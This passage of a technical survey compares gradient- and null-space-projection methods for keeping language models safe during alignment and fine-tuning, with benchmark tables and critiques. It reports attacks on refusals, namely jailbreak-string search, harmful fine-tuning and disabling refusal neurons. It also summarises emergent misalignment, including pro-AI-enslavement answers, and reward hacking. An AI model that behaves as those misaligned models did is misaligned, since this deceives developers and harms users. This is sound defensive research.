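The original Llama model already scored 88.5% on XSTest and 89.85% on Stereotype. Ordinary SFT-DPO lowered the Stereotype score to 72.61%, while adding OGPSA kept it at 88.12%, so OGPSA's gain there comes mostly from preserving existing behaviour. The original model scored lower on WildChat (15.8%) and StrongReject (56.59%), where it had to learn new refusals, and it learned fewer with projection. Adding OGPSA to SFT-DPO reduced the StrongReject score from 99.87% to 94.48%. This looks like the usual trade-off between plasticity and stability, here between different safety behaviours.

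The DPO results on Qwen are the main evidence against the idea that projection generally reduces safety, since all four safety scores rose with projection. Ordinary DPO had reached only 63.60% on StrongReject, compared with 90.48% for SFT, so there was more room to improve. But that doesn't explain why removing part of the safety gradient would help. One possibility is that DPO also rewards features of the refusals unrelated to safety, such as their style, and that these overlap with the reference gradients. Sun, Zhang and colleagues leave measuring gradient conflict to future work.

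An attack that automatically searches for a jailbreak string also became less effective. Adding OGPSA to SFT lowered the attack's success rate against Qwen from 32% to 26%, and adding it to DPO lowered the rate from 54% to 24%. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the original model.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues report no error bars. They say the WildChat test has 219 prompts, which would put the standard error of a difference at nearly 5 points. Llama's 13.6-point drop is well above that, but most other changes on WildChat are not.

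### Subspace rank, refresh interval and cost

In the DPO experiments on Qwen, protecting only the helpfulness gradient left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while protecting only the truthfulness gradient raised it to 3.17%. Protecting a single gradient averaged over both datasets did about as well, at 3.28%. Protecting two separate directions raised the score to 3.35% and also did better than the averaged gradient on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, with 63.40% compared to 61.00%.

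The second direction did not help in SFT, although Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe those results as consistent. Using one averaged gradient gave 63.40% on IFEval, and using two directions gave 63.03%. Protecting truthfulness in SFT raised IFEval from 57.30% to 62.85% but lowered safety, as measured by StrongReject, from 90.48% to 86.09%. Protecting helpfulness raised StrongReject slightly, to 91.60%, but raised IFEval by less than a point.

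The refresh interval had a larger effect.

| Training and refresh | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no projection | 63.60% | 1.57% | 73.43% | 63.22% |
| DPO, never refreshed | 65.07% | 1.50% | 74.93% | 60.81% |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 65.04% | 2.91% | 72.93% | 61.92% |
| DPO, every 5 steps | 72.64% | 3.35% | 72.79% | 63.40% |
| DPO, every 2 steps | 80.59% | 3.49% | 72.36% | 59.89% |
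| SFT, no projection | 90.48% | 0.79% | 72.00% | 57.30% |
| SFT, never refreshed | 89.04% | 1.02% | 73.29% | 58.04% |
| SFT, every 30 steps | 87.43% | 3.61% | 73.21% | 63.03% |
| SFT, every 15 steps | 87.69% | 3.56% | 72.29% | 64.14% |
| SFT, every 5 steps | 89.76% | 3.68% | 71.36% | 61.92% |

Without refreshing the gradients, SimpleQA gets almost no protection, so the initial ones become outdated within a few hundred steps at most. More frequent refreshing improves StrongReject results in DPO, which is further evidence against a simple loss of safety signal. But MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, falls in both DPO and SFT as refreshing becomes more frequent, when better protection of capability should raise it. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they are a reason to doubt that two gradients represent general capability.

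Sun, Zhang and colleagues also compared OGPSA with GPM, the method that protects each layer's main input directions. In SFT on Qwen, the Avg. Gain was 39.06% for OGPSA, 33.91% for ordinary SFT and 32.64% for GPM. SimpleQA again accounts for more than all of OGPSA's lead over GPM, so the other benchmarks combined favour GPM on this measure. By plain averages, OGPSA was 1.2 points ahead of GPM on capability and 0.4 points behind on safety.

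OGPSA lengthened SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, a 61% increase. It processed only 11% more tokens, so most of the extra time probably went into storing and projecting gradients, each of which has as many entries as the model has parameters. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data took longer, at 4 hours 5 minutes.

### A reference set of mathematics problems

If OGPSA protects only what its reference data covers, a different reference set should protect different abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested this during SFT of Qwen by replacing both reference datasets with 200 school math problems from GSM8K.

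| Benchmark | Ordinary SFT | Default reference set | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 64.2% | 57.6% | 66.2% |
| StrongReject | 90.48% | 87.37% | 91.23% |
| SimpleQA | 0.79% | 3.61% | 3.44% |
| MMLU | 72.00% | 73.21% | 73.07% |
| IFEval | 57.30% | 63.03% | 60.63% |
| AIME 2024 | 8.82% | 9.22% | 10.98% |

The mathematics problems restored nearly as much factual accuracy as the truthfulness examples, without the drop in safety. The Avg. Gain formula gives about 43.6% for this run, higher than the default set's 39.06%.

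Protection extends beyond the reference data here, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reference directions must match the abilities one wants to keep. GSM8K contains few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. Perhaps the gradients of very different datasets share a component, such as the tendency to answer a question at all, that safety training opposes. The effect of sample size fits this explanation, since in DPO 50 examples per direction restored SimpleQA performance as well as 200 did. If it is right, the drop in SimpleQA performance after safety training may be due more to refusals than to lost knowledge.

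### Keeping more of the safety gradient

In SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues keep more of the safety gradient by projecting only against the reasoning examples that conflict least with it. For example, suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and two reasoning examples have gradients (−1, 1) and (0, 1). Their average is (−0.5, 1), and projecting the safety gradient against it leaves (0.8, 0.4), which has 80% of the original squared length. Dropping the first example leaves the safety gradient unchanged, but a safety step then raises that example's loss by 1.0 per unit of learning rate, compared with 0.4 when projecting against the average.

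A simpler way to limit the side effects of safety training is to give the harmful examples less weight. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared this with low-rank orthogonal projection as a way to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Halving the weight lowered the scores on two safety benchmarks from 0.96 and 0.979 to 0.86 and 0.878. Projection reduced over-refusal by a comparable amount overall and kept the safety scores at 0.95 and 0.981. PCGrad, which also changes the gradient's direction, had almost the same safety scores as projection. These results support changing the gradient's direction rather than shrinking it, but they don't show that the low-rank subspace is safer than PCGrad.

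### NSPO: the null space of general-task activations

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, a method that protects layer inputs instead of loss gradients. NSPO builds on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In NSPO, a separate safety classifier scores the responses.

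Before training, NSPO passes 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks through the model. For each layer, it collects the input vectors as the columns of a matrix K and computes KKᵀ. Much as in Adam-NSCL, it then projects each safety gradient G onto the span of the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005 to get G′.

The cutoff is an absolute number, whereas GPM uses a share of total energy. Since KKᵀ is a sum over tokens, doubling the reference data with similar text roughly doubles every eigenvalue and moves more directions above the cutoff.

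NSPO computes this subspace only once. Doing the same failed for OGPSA, probably because OGPSA stores loss gradients, which change as the weights move. NSPO instead stores information about each layer's inputs on the reference data, and its null-space updates keep those inputs nearly fixed.

### The descent theorem

Niu and colleagues prove that, for some positive learning rate, an NSPO step does not raise the safety loss. The proof uses the fact that the inner product of G and G′ equals the squared length of G′, so it cannot be negative.

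The same is true of orthogonal projection onto any subspace, even one chosen at random. The theorem also allows G′ to be zero, in which case training makes no progress, and it sets no minimum on progress when G′ is nonzero. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether enough of the safety gradient remains after projection. They are also needed to determine whether a lower training loss makes the model refuse requests unlike those in the training data.

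### Safety and capability under NSPO

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on seven safety and seven capability benchmarks. Selected results appear below. For the first three benchmarks, the figure is the share of harmful responses, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Llama: before / after | Qwen: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50% / 0.18% | 13.83% / 0.50% |
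| SORRY-Bench | 34.15% / 16.81% | 41.88% / 19.54% |
| ALERT | 3.81% / 1.00% | 8.62% / 0.81% |
| MMLU | 63.79% / 63.64% | 71.71% / 71.74% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15% / 93.23% | 94.35% / 94.33% |
| MATH | 27.55% / 27.10% | 74.80% / 75.05% |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37% / 13.43% | 24.07% / 24.05% |

On the other four safety benchmarks, both models gave harmful responses less than 4% of the time even before training, which leaves little room to detect whether projection makes safety training less effective. SORRY-Bench, the hardest test, is more informative, and some other methods did slightly better than NSPO on it. PeCAN reduced Llama's harmful response rate to 12.79%, and W-DOOR reduced Qwen's to 15.00%. But PeCAN also lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 16 points, and W-DOOR halved Qwen's MATH score, while NSPO preserved nearly all of the model's capability.

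Some of that may be due to reinforcement learning. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the safety tax to supervised training on responses the model did not write. Such training spreads gradients over the whole response, including parts unrelated to safety. OGPSA's SFT data has this problem, while NSPO trains on the model's own responses.

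An ablation separates the effect of projection from that of GRPO. Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty for departing from the original model, and NSPO replaces this with projection. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls the model back towards unsafe behaviour. When they ran GRPO with neither the penalty nor projection, the model became safe but lost a lot of general capability. With the KL penalty, it kept its capability but lost much of the safety gain, while NSPO largely kept both. The projection therefore helps protect capability during safety training. It is less certain how projection compares with a well-tuned penalty, because the ablation includes only one KL setting. The paper's text gives that coefficient as 0.1, but its hyperparameter table gives 0.001, which would be a far weaker penalty.

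NSPO took 5% to 8% more time per step than GRPO without the penalty, but it was about 20% faster than standard GRPO.

### How the reference data and cutoff affect NSPO

Niu and colleagues varied the cutoff on Qwen from 0.0005 to 0.05. A higher cutoff protects fewer directions and should make safety easier to learn. Across this range, the average rate of harmful responses on six benchmarks fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, and average capability fell from 59.3% to 59.1%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but runs with nearly the same settings differ by more. For example, the SORRY-Bench result was 19.54% in the main experiment and 23.86% in one of the ablations. Within this range, the size of the protected subspace therefore hardly limited what the model learned about safety.

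As the reference sample grew from 512 to 2,048 examples, the average rate of harmful responses rose from 4.1% to 4.9% and then fell to 4.5%. Capability rose from 58.8% to 59.3% at 1,024 examples and then levelled off. These scores do not support the paper's claim that a larger sample steadily improves capability and weakens safety.

The choice of reference data mattered little, much as in OGPSA's test with mathematics problems. Qwen scored 24.45% on LiveCodeBench with a mathematics-only reference set and 24.37% with a code-only one. On GSM8K, it scored 82.94% with only mathematics and 83.17% with only code. The one visible gap was in general instruction following, where it scored 92.36% on AlpacaEval with only code and 94.41% with the mixture. Strong input directions are probably common to most kinds of text, so a sample from one domain covers many of the directions that matter for another.

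These results are encouraging, but neither NSPO's benchmarks nor OGPSA's test how a model handles long documents, whether it can use software tools, or whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. OGPSA's evaluation uses only the unsafe half of XSTest, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

### DNAlign: projecting control signals

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steers the model during generation without changing its weights. At each token, it adds a control signal u to the model's internal state. A small network trained on human preferences estimates how good the eventual response will be, and DNAlign adjusts u over 100 steps to raise that estimate. It then removes from u the component along the main directions of the model's final-layer states on 20,000 neutral prompts.

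A projected control signal can alter the representation of neutral content, although Dang and colleagues say it cannot. The null-space argument applies to weight changes, which the layer multiplies by its input. A control signal u is instead added to the state z, giving z + u even when u and z are perpendicular. If the output layer is V, the scores for the next token change by Vu, whatever the prompt. Projection keeps the state's components along the protected directions fixed, but the scores may also depend on the other components.

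In the experiments, the method raised the scores that a reward model gave to responses. On HH-RLHF, a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the average reward rose from 0.14 to 1.23 for Vicuna-7B and from 0.55 to 0.94 for Qwen-7B. Reward also rose on three sets of harmful prompts from other sources. On six sets of harmless prompts from other sources, the responses stayed about as varied and as close to reference answers as the original model's, though an overall quality score was slightly lower on some of these sets.

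These tests cover more than the neutral prompts that define the subspace, but they don't measure knowledge. "Coherence" here means word overlap with a reference answer, so a fluent but false response could also score well. The study of the projection matrix varies only the number of prompts used to compute it, and no run omits the projection. The closest comparison is RE-Control, an earlier method that also steers the model with control signals. On Qwen-7B, RE-Control scored 0.420 for coherence on HH-RLHF, compared with 0.425 for DNAlign and 0.419 for the original model, so there was very little damage for projection to prevent.

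## Fine-tuning projected away from safety directions

When a developer fine-tunes a model that already refuses harmful requests, safety becomes the protected objective, and the gradient for the user's task is projected away from the safety directions. If projection removes too much of that gradient, the model should learn the user's task less well.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on a user's data can weaken a model's refusals, and the loss has no term for refusals to correct this. Harmful examples weaken them directly by training the model to comply. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 3% to 96%.

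Harmless data can have a similar effect. After training on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions, the model failed to refuse 87% of harmful requests. GPT-4 rated its answers as less harmful, though, with an average score of 2.25 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, compared with 4.66 after training on harmful examples.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that safety training is shallow and easily broken. If refusing depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response, a small general shift towards answering could undo it. In the paper's own tests, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics raised its rate of harmful responses on one benchmark from 5.0% to 27.8%.

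### SafeGrad: correcting the user's gradient

SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, computes a gradient g on the user's data and a gradient a on a small set of safety examples. The update is g′ + ρa, where ρ is usually 1 and g′ is g after conflict-only projection against a, which removes any component of g that opposes a. Adding ρa also trains the model on the safety examples.

The safety loss is a KL penalty that compares the model's output distribution on harmful prompts with that of the original model. Its gradient is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, so projection has no effect until the model has drifted. After that, the negative gradient points back towards the original behaviour on those prompts.

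Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples per task, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. They also used 100 safety examples. The table averages results over five proportions of harmful examples.

| Task and model | Harmful responses: plain / SafeGrad | Task accuracy: plain / SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-4B | 49.4% / 4.0% | 94.3% / 93.7% |
| News topics, Gemma-3-4B | 42.0% / 3.9% | 86.7% / 85.9% |
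| Mathematics, Gemma-3-4B | 33.2% / 3.8% | 60.0% / 66.2% |
| Sentiment, Llama-3-8B | 53.1% / 2.9% | 94.7% / 94.5% |
| Sentiment, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% / 5.8% | 95.3% / 95.0% |

Accuracy fell by less than a point on the classification tasks and rose by 6 points in mathematics. The share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data had little effect on protection. On the sentiment task with Gemma, the rate of harmful responses stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%, while under plain fine-tuning it rose from 34.9% at the lowest share to 53.8% at the highest.

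Results with 20% harmful data give a rough idea of how much projection contributes. SafeInstr, an earlier method, simply mixes the safety examples into the user's data.

| Training on the sentiment task | Harmful responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Safety examples mixed in (SafeInstr) | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| SafeGrad with ordinary refusal training | 11.7% | 93.7% |
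| SafeGrad with the KL penalty | 4.4% | 93.5% |

Adding safety data with SafeInstr lowers the harmful rate by 21 points, and switching to SafeGrad's update lowers it by another 21. The second drop may not be due to projection alone, because the two methods also use safety data differently. Safety examples make up about 9% of SafeInstr's training data, whereas SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step and gives it equal weight. A run with that gradient but no projection would separate the two effects, but the published comparisons do not include one.

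The measured angles make this missing run more important. With a 25% harmful share, the cosine between the user's gradient and the safety gradient was −0.05. At that angle, plain addition would raise the safety loss only if the user's gradient were more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. This could happen with the KL penalty, because its gradient is small while the model stays close to the original, but Yi and colleagues do not report gradient lengths.

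In SafeGrad, projection alone could not make up for a poor safety gradient. With ten safety examples and 10% harmful data in the fine-tuning set, 31.5% of the model's responses were harmful when the gradient came from refusal training, and 4.6% when it came from the KL penalty. The KL version used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning.

### Safe LoRA: projecting a finished update

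Safe LoRA waits until fine-tuning is over and needs no safety examples. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from those of its safety-trained chat version:

V = W_aligned − W_base

They treat V as the direction of safety training. If ΔW is the update that LoRA learned, the exact version of the method replaces it with ĈΔW, where

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Safe LoRA replaces the update ΔW with its projection onto the safety directions only in layers where the cosine between the two is below a threshold. Unlike the other methods here, it keeps the part of the update within the safety directions and discards the rest.

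This formula has two problems. If V is a square matrix of full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and projection changes nothing. Also, a subspace contains the negative of every vector in it, so projection leaves an update of −V unchanged, even though that update would undo safety training completely.

Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This is not a true projection, because it multiplies the update's component along each singular direction of V by s²/‖V‖, where s is the singular value. For example, if V has singular values of 0.3 and 0.4, the update keeps 18% of its component along one direction and 32% along the other. Halving V would halve both figures. Safe LoRA can therefore reduce harm just by shrinking the update.

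In the table, harmfulness is a GPT-4 score from 1 to 5. Task performance is word overlap with a reference summary for the dialogue summaries, and a general chat score from 1 to 10 for the other two datasets. The mixed set combines 1,000 dialogues with 100 harmful examples, so 9% of its examples are harmful.

| Model and data | Harmfulness: plain / Safe LoRA | Performance: plain / Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
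| Llama-2-7B, harmful only | 4.66 / 1.06 | 4.54 / 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful only | 4.64 / 1.10 | 5.85 / 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, mixed dialogues | 2.63 / 1.30 | 50.7% / 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, mixed dialogues | 1.65 / 1.27 | 49.4% / 49.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmless dialogues | 1.27 / 1.06 | 49.6% / 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless dialogues | 1.16 / 1.15 | 49.0% / 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 2.25 / 1.09 | 5.06 / 5.62 |

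Fine-tuning on only harmful data is a poor test of whether Safe LoRA preserves useful learning, because the data contains nothing worth keeping. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 scored 1.06 for harmfulness and 6.31 for chat, almost exactly its scores after Safe LoRA, so deleting the whole update would have worked just as well.

Dialogue summaries are a better test, since the original Llama-2 scored only 34%. On this task, Safe LoRA projected 7 of the 64 adapted weight matrices and kept nearly all of the improvement from fine-tuning. Projecting more layers reduced performance further. SafeInstr, with ten safety examples, did about as well on the mixed set. It scored 1.32 for harmfulness and 50.2% for summaries on Llama-2, and 1.24 and 48.9% on Llama-3.

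Djuhera and colleagues later tested Safe LoRA on four models, each fine-tuned separately on harmless mathematics and medical questions. Averaged over the eight runs, the share of harmful responses on one benchmark was 12.2% before fine-tuning, 23.2% after plain fine-tuning, 16.4% with Safe LoRA and 12.0% when safety examples were mixed into the training data. Task accuracy was 70.3% with plain fine-tuning, 70.3% with added safety examples and 71.0% with Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA caused no visible loss of capability, but it reversed only about 60% of the increase in harmful responses.

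### GuardSpace: leaving responses to harmful prompts unchanged

GuardSpace applies the null-space idea behind Adam-NSCL to harmful prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, pass 520 such prompts through the model and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X. They then build a matrix P that projects onto the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalues of zero. During fine-tuning, the layer uses the weights

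W′ + BAP

where B and A are the trainable low-rank matrices and W′ is frozen. Since PX = 0, the layer's output on those prompts stays the same however B and A change.

The protection is probably only approximate, as with the earlier null-space methods. Llama-2-7B's layers have at least 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts contain more tokens than that if they average eight or more each. The method would then have to treat some small eigenvalues as zero.

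GuardSpace also computes its starting values, B₀ and A₀, from the SVD of WXXᵀ, which ranks components of the weights by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts. It uses the 128 weakest components and sets W′ = W − B₀A₀P so that the model's initial outputs don't change.

The main tests used a harmful share of 10%.

| Task and model | Harmful responses: plain / GuardSpace | Task accuracy: plain / GuardSpace |
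|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 48.0% / 1.2% | 94.5% / 95.6% |
| News topics, Llama-2-7B | 17.6% / 2.4% | 84.3% / 85.6% |
| Mathematics, Llama-2-7B | 56.0% / 3.6% | 23.8% / 28.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen-2-7B | 30.0% / 3.2% | 66.4% / 65.4% |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% / 2.8% | 69.8% / 70.2% |

When the harmful share of the data in the Llama-2 mathematics test rose to 20%, 60.0% of the model's responses were harmful after plain fine-tuning, compared with 2.4% after fine-tuning with GuardSpace. Accuracy was almost equal.

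GuardSpace's ablation isolates projection better than SafeGrad's does, because GuardSpace never trains on refusals. It uses harmful prompts only to measure layer inputs. These are the results for Llama-2 on mathematics:

| Special starting point | Null-space projection | Harmful responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Yes | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| No | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
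| Yes | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Projection accounts for nearly all of the safety, and the starting point for most of the accuracy gain. This is strong evidence that projection can protect refusals without added safety training, though it needs enough reference data. The harmful rate was 24.8% with 120 harmful prompts and 4–6% with more than about 220.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA on the same tasks. With Llama-2, it reduced harmful responses only from 56.0% to 36.0% on the mathematics task. On the sentiment task, it reduced them from 48.0% to 11.2%, but accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.2%, one of the few clear capability losses in these experiments.

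### NeuronGuard: choosing the protected gradient at random

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks on the finished model rather than harmful examples in the user's data. One such attack disables the few neurons a model relies on most for refusals. NeuronGuard finds those neurons with simple classifiers, switches them off during training and teaches the model to refuse without them. A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs similar with and without the neurons.

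This safety loss gives a gradient a, and the user's task gives a gradient g. When they conflict, NeuronGuard randomly picks one to correct and leaves the other alone:

update = a + g − (a·g / ‖a‖²) a, or a + g − (a·g / ‖g‖²) g

So neither objective always takes priority. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on four tasks with 2,000 examples each. They report that the task data contained no harmful examples. On Llama's sentiment task, the neuron attack succeeded 89% of the time after plain fine-tuning and 4% with NeuronGuard. Five jailbreak methods had succeeded 15% to 35% of the time, and NeuronGuard cut this to 1% or less.

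Average accuracy across all models and tasks fell from 83.0% to 80.1%. The largest drop was 7 points, for Qwen on mathematics. SafeGrad and GuardSpace reported smaller drops, although the safety objective here is also more demanding.

An ablation on Llama's sentiment task appears to show a huge benefit from projection.

| Training rule | Accuracy | Success of neuron attack |
|---|---|---|
| Add both gradients | 59% | 80% |
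| Project both when they conflict | 66% | 22% |
| Project one at random | 92% | 4% |
| Project one at random, refusal training only | 92% | 71% |

The last row omits the training with neurons switched off, so that training is also essential for resisting the neuron attack.

But the accuracy results are hard to explain by geometry. Averaged over the random choice, NeuronGuard's update is exactly halfway between plain addition and projecting both gradients. In the earlier two-weight example, plain addition gives (0.4, 0.8) and projecting both gives (0.64, 1.28). The two random options are (1, 0.8) and (0.04, 1.28), which average (0.52, 1.04). One would therefore expect NeuronGuard's accuracy to fall between 59% and 66%, but it is 92%.

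The results are averages over ten seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps fully protecting each objective in turn works better than compromising at every step, but Gao and colleagues do not test this. They varied the weight of the safety loss only with projection switched on, so it is unclear whether a well-chosen weight would have prevented the collapse under plain addition.

### Testing whether safety has its own directions

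Safe LoRA is based on the assumption that the difference between aligned and base weights contains information specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They built two kinds of candidate subspace, the first from the difference between each base model and its official aligned version. The second came from the difference between the base model and a copy they fine-tuned only on safe responses from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. In each layer, they took the SVD of the difference and kept the k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. They varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

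They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on three datasets:

- a useful set of 20,000 mathematics problems
- a harmful set of 4,000 unsafe responses from BeaverTails
- a contaminated set with 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples

After training, they projected the complete update ΔW in one of two ways:

- onto the subspace: UUᵀΔW
- away from the subspace: (I − UUᵀ)ΔW

They added the result back to the starting model. As controls, they used randomly chosen singular vectors and directions from a random matrix.

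The harmful and useful updates were both spread evenly. The share of each update's squared length inside the subspace grew roughly in proportion to k, as it did for random directions. This is evidence against the subspace being specific to safety, because such a subspace should contain more of the harmful update than of the useful one.

The chosen directions did have an unusually strong effect on behaviour. The next table compares keeping the strongest half of the alignment directions with keeping a random half of the singular vectors. The accuracy figures come from models trained on the useful set, and the harmfulness scores, which range from 1 to 5, come from models trained on the harmful set.

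| Model | Accuracy: before / after | Accuracy: strongest half / random half | Harmfulness: before / after | Harmfulness: strongest half / random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% / 36% | 25% / 23% | 2.80 / 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% / 61% | 55% / 53% | 1.55 / 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% / 72% | 65% / 64% | 1.47 / 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 81% | 76% / 74% | 1.30 / 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.53 |
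| Llama-2-7B | 20% / 30% | 26% / 25% | 1.74 / 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.09 |

In every model, keeping the part of an update that lies in the strongest alignment directions preserved more mathematical ability and more harmful behavior than keeping a part that lies in random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that updates in these directions have a large effect whatever their purpose. The result for harmful updates also counts against Safe LoRA's rule, which keeps the part of an update that lies in the alignment directions.

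However, the effects on accuracy and harmfulness were not always equal. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest half retained 60% of the accuracy gain, compared with 50% for a random half, and 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21%. The advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for accuracy in four of the five models, so these directions may be somewhat more important for safety than for mathematics.

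The contaminated set tests whether projection can use such a difference. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more alignment directions from the update, both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell. Removing the same number of random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate but accuracy more slowly, so targeting the alignment directions was worse.

To check whether the safety directions might still lie somewhere else, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the main directions of different updates, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. The alignment and harmful updates both strongly affect safety, but they were never the pair with the largest overlap in any model or layer. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more. In the safety-tuned models, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

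Results for internal activations were similar. Mathematics prompts sometimes shared more of their main activation directions with a set of harmful prompts than two sets of harmful prompts shared with each other. The weight-space results also held for a Llama model safety-tuned with DPO, and no single layer tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B separated safety from learning. In two Qwen models, general knowledge stayed stable and refusals of harmless requests were few, so neither lost knowledge nor excessive refusal explains the changes in harmfulness.

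If safety and useful learning depend on the same directions, removing those directions reduces both. A projection removes harm selectively only if it deletes a larger share of the harmful update than of the useful one, and projecting out the subspaces in this study did not do that.

### Why other methods lose so little accuracy

GuardSpace's results are hard to dismiss, because projection alone cut harmful responses from 56.0% to 5.2% without lowering accuracy. But GuardSpace and Ponkshe et al. restrict different sides of the weight matrix. Ponkshe et al. use UUᵀΔW, which limits the output directions an update can change, while GuardSpace uses BAP, which limits the inputs an update responds to.

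Suppose harmful prompts give a layer the input (1, 0) and mathematics problems give it (0, 1). A harmful update and a useful update could respond to different inputs but change the output in the same direction. An output-side projection would remove both updates or neither, while an input-side projection could block the harmful one and leave the useful one unchanged. The overlap in activations suggests that real inputs are less cleanly separated, but GuardSpace requires only that enough of the input from mathematics problems lie outside the main directions of harmful prompts.

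The timing of the projection also matters. Ponkshe and colleagues delete part of an update after training, when the model can no longer compensate. Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0 and the target is 2. Ordinary training reaches (1, 1), and deleting the change in w₁ afterwards leaves an output of 1. If projection blocks w₁ from the start, training can reach (0, 2), which gives the correct output. SafeGrad, GuardSpace and NeuronGuard all apply their constraints during training. Safe LoRA applies its projection after training, but limits the damage by changing only some layers.

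The methods also differ in how much they remove. SafeGrad projects against one current gradient. At the measured angles, this removes less than 3% of the first-order progress on the user's task. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe and colleagues remove up to 99% of a layer's output directions. Their results are therefore weak evidence against SafeGrad, which needs only the sign and size of an inner product, not a separate safety subspace.

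The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of "safety directions." *Safety at One Shot* (2026) defines them by gradients and finds that the gradient from a single refusal example nearly spans the subspace of a whole batch. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies models that detect harmful content, uses differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Either subspace could be small and still overlap with useful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusals in one fixed model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace specific to safety. Directions that control refusals at the start of fine-tuning may stop doing so as the weights change.

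The choice of tasks may also hide some of how much a constraint limits learning. Sentiment and topic classification are easy to learn, so a constraint has little effect on final accuracy. In mathematics, plain fine-tuning sometimes made the model worse. Gemma-2-9B scored 77.2% before training, 69.8% after plain fine-tuning and 70.2% with GuardSpace. A method that mostly keeps the model from changing can look harmless or even helpful on such a task.

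The user tasks in these experiments also have little to do with the requests that models refuse. A hospital training a model to discuss overdoses, or a security company training one to analyse malware, needs it to answer questions that resemble harmful ones. The gradients and layer inputs for these tasks would probably overlap much more with the protected directions, so projection would remove more of what the model is meant to learn.

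## Projection against emergent misalignment and reward hacking

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour across many unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, including answers in favour of AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

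Reward hacking occurs in reinforcement learning when a model earns a high score without achieving what its developer intended. The training score is called the proxy reward, and performance on the intended task is called the true reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that developers have documented reward hacking in recent frontier models.

The methods in earlier sections used data from the protected objective. That is harder here, because the harm may appear on topics that the developer did not think to test. Researchers instead look for the direction along which training introduces the unwanted behaviour and restrict learning along it.

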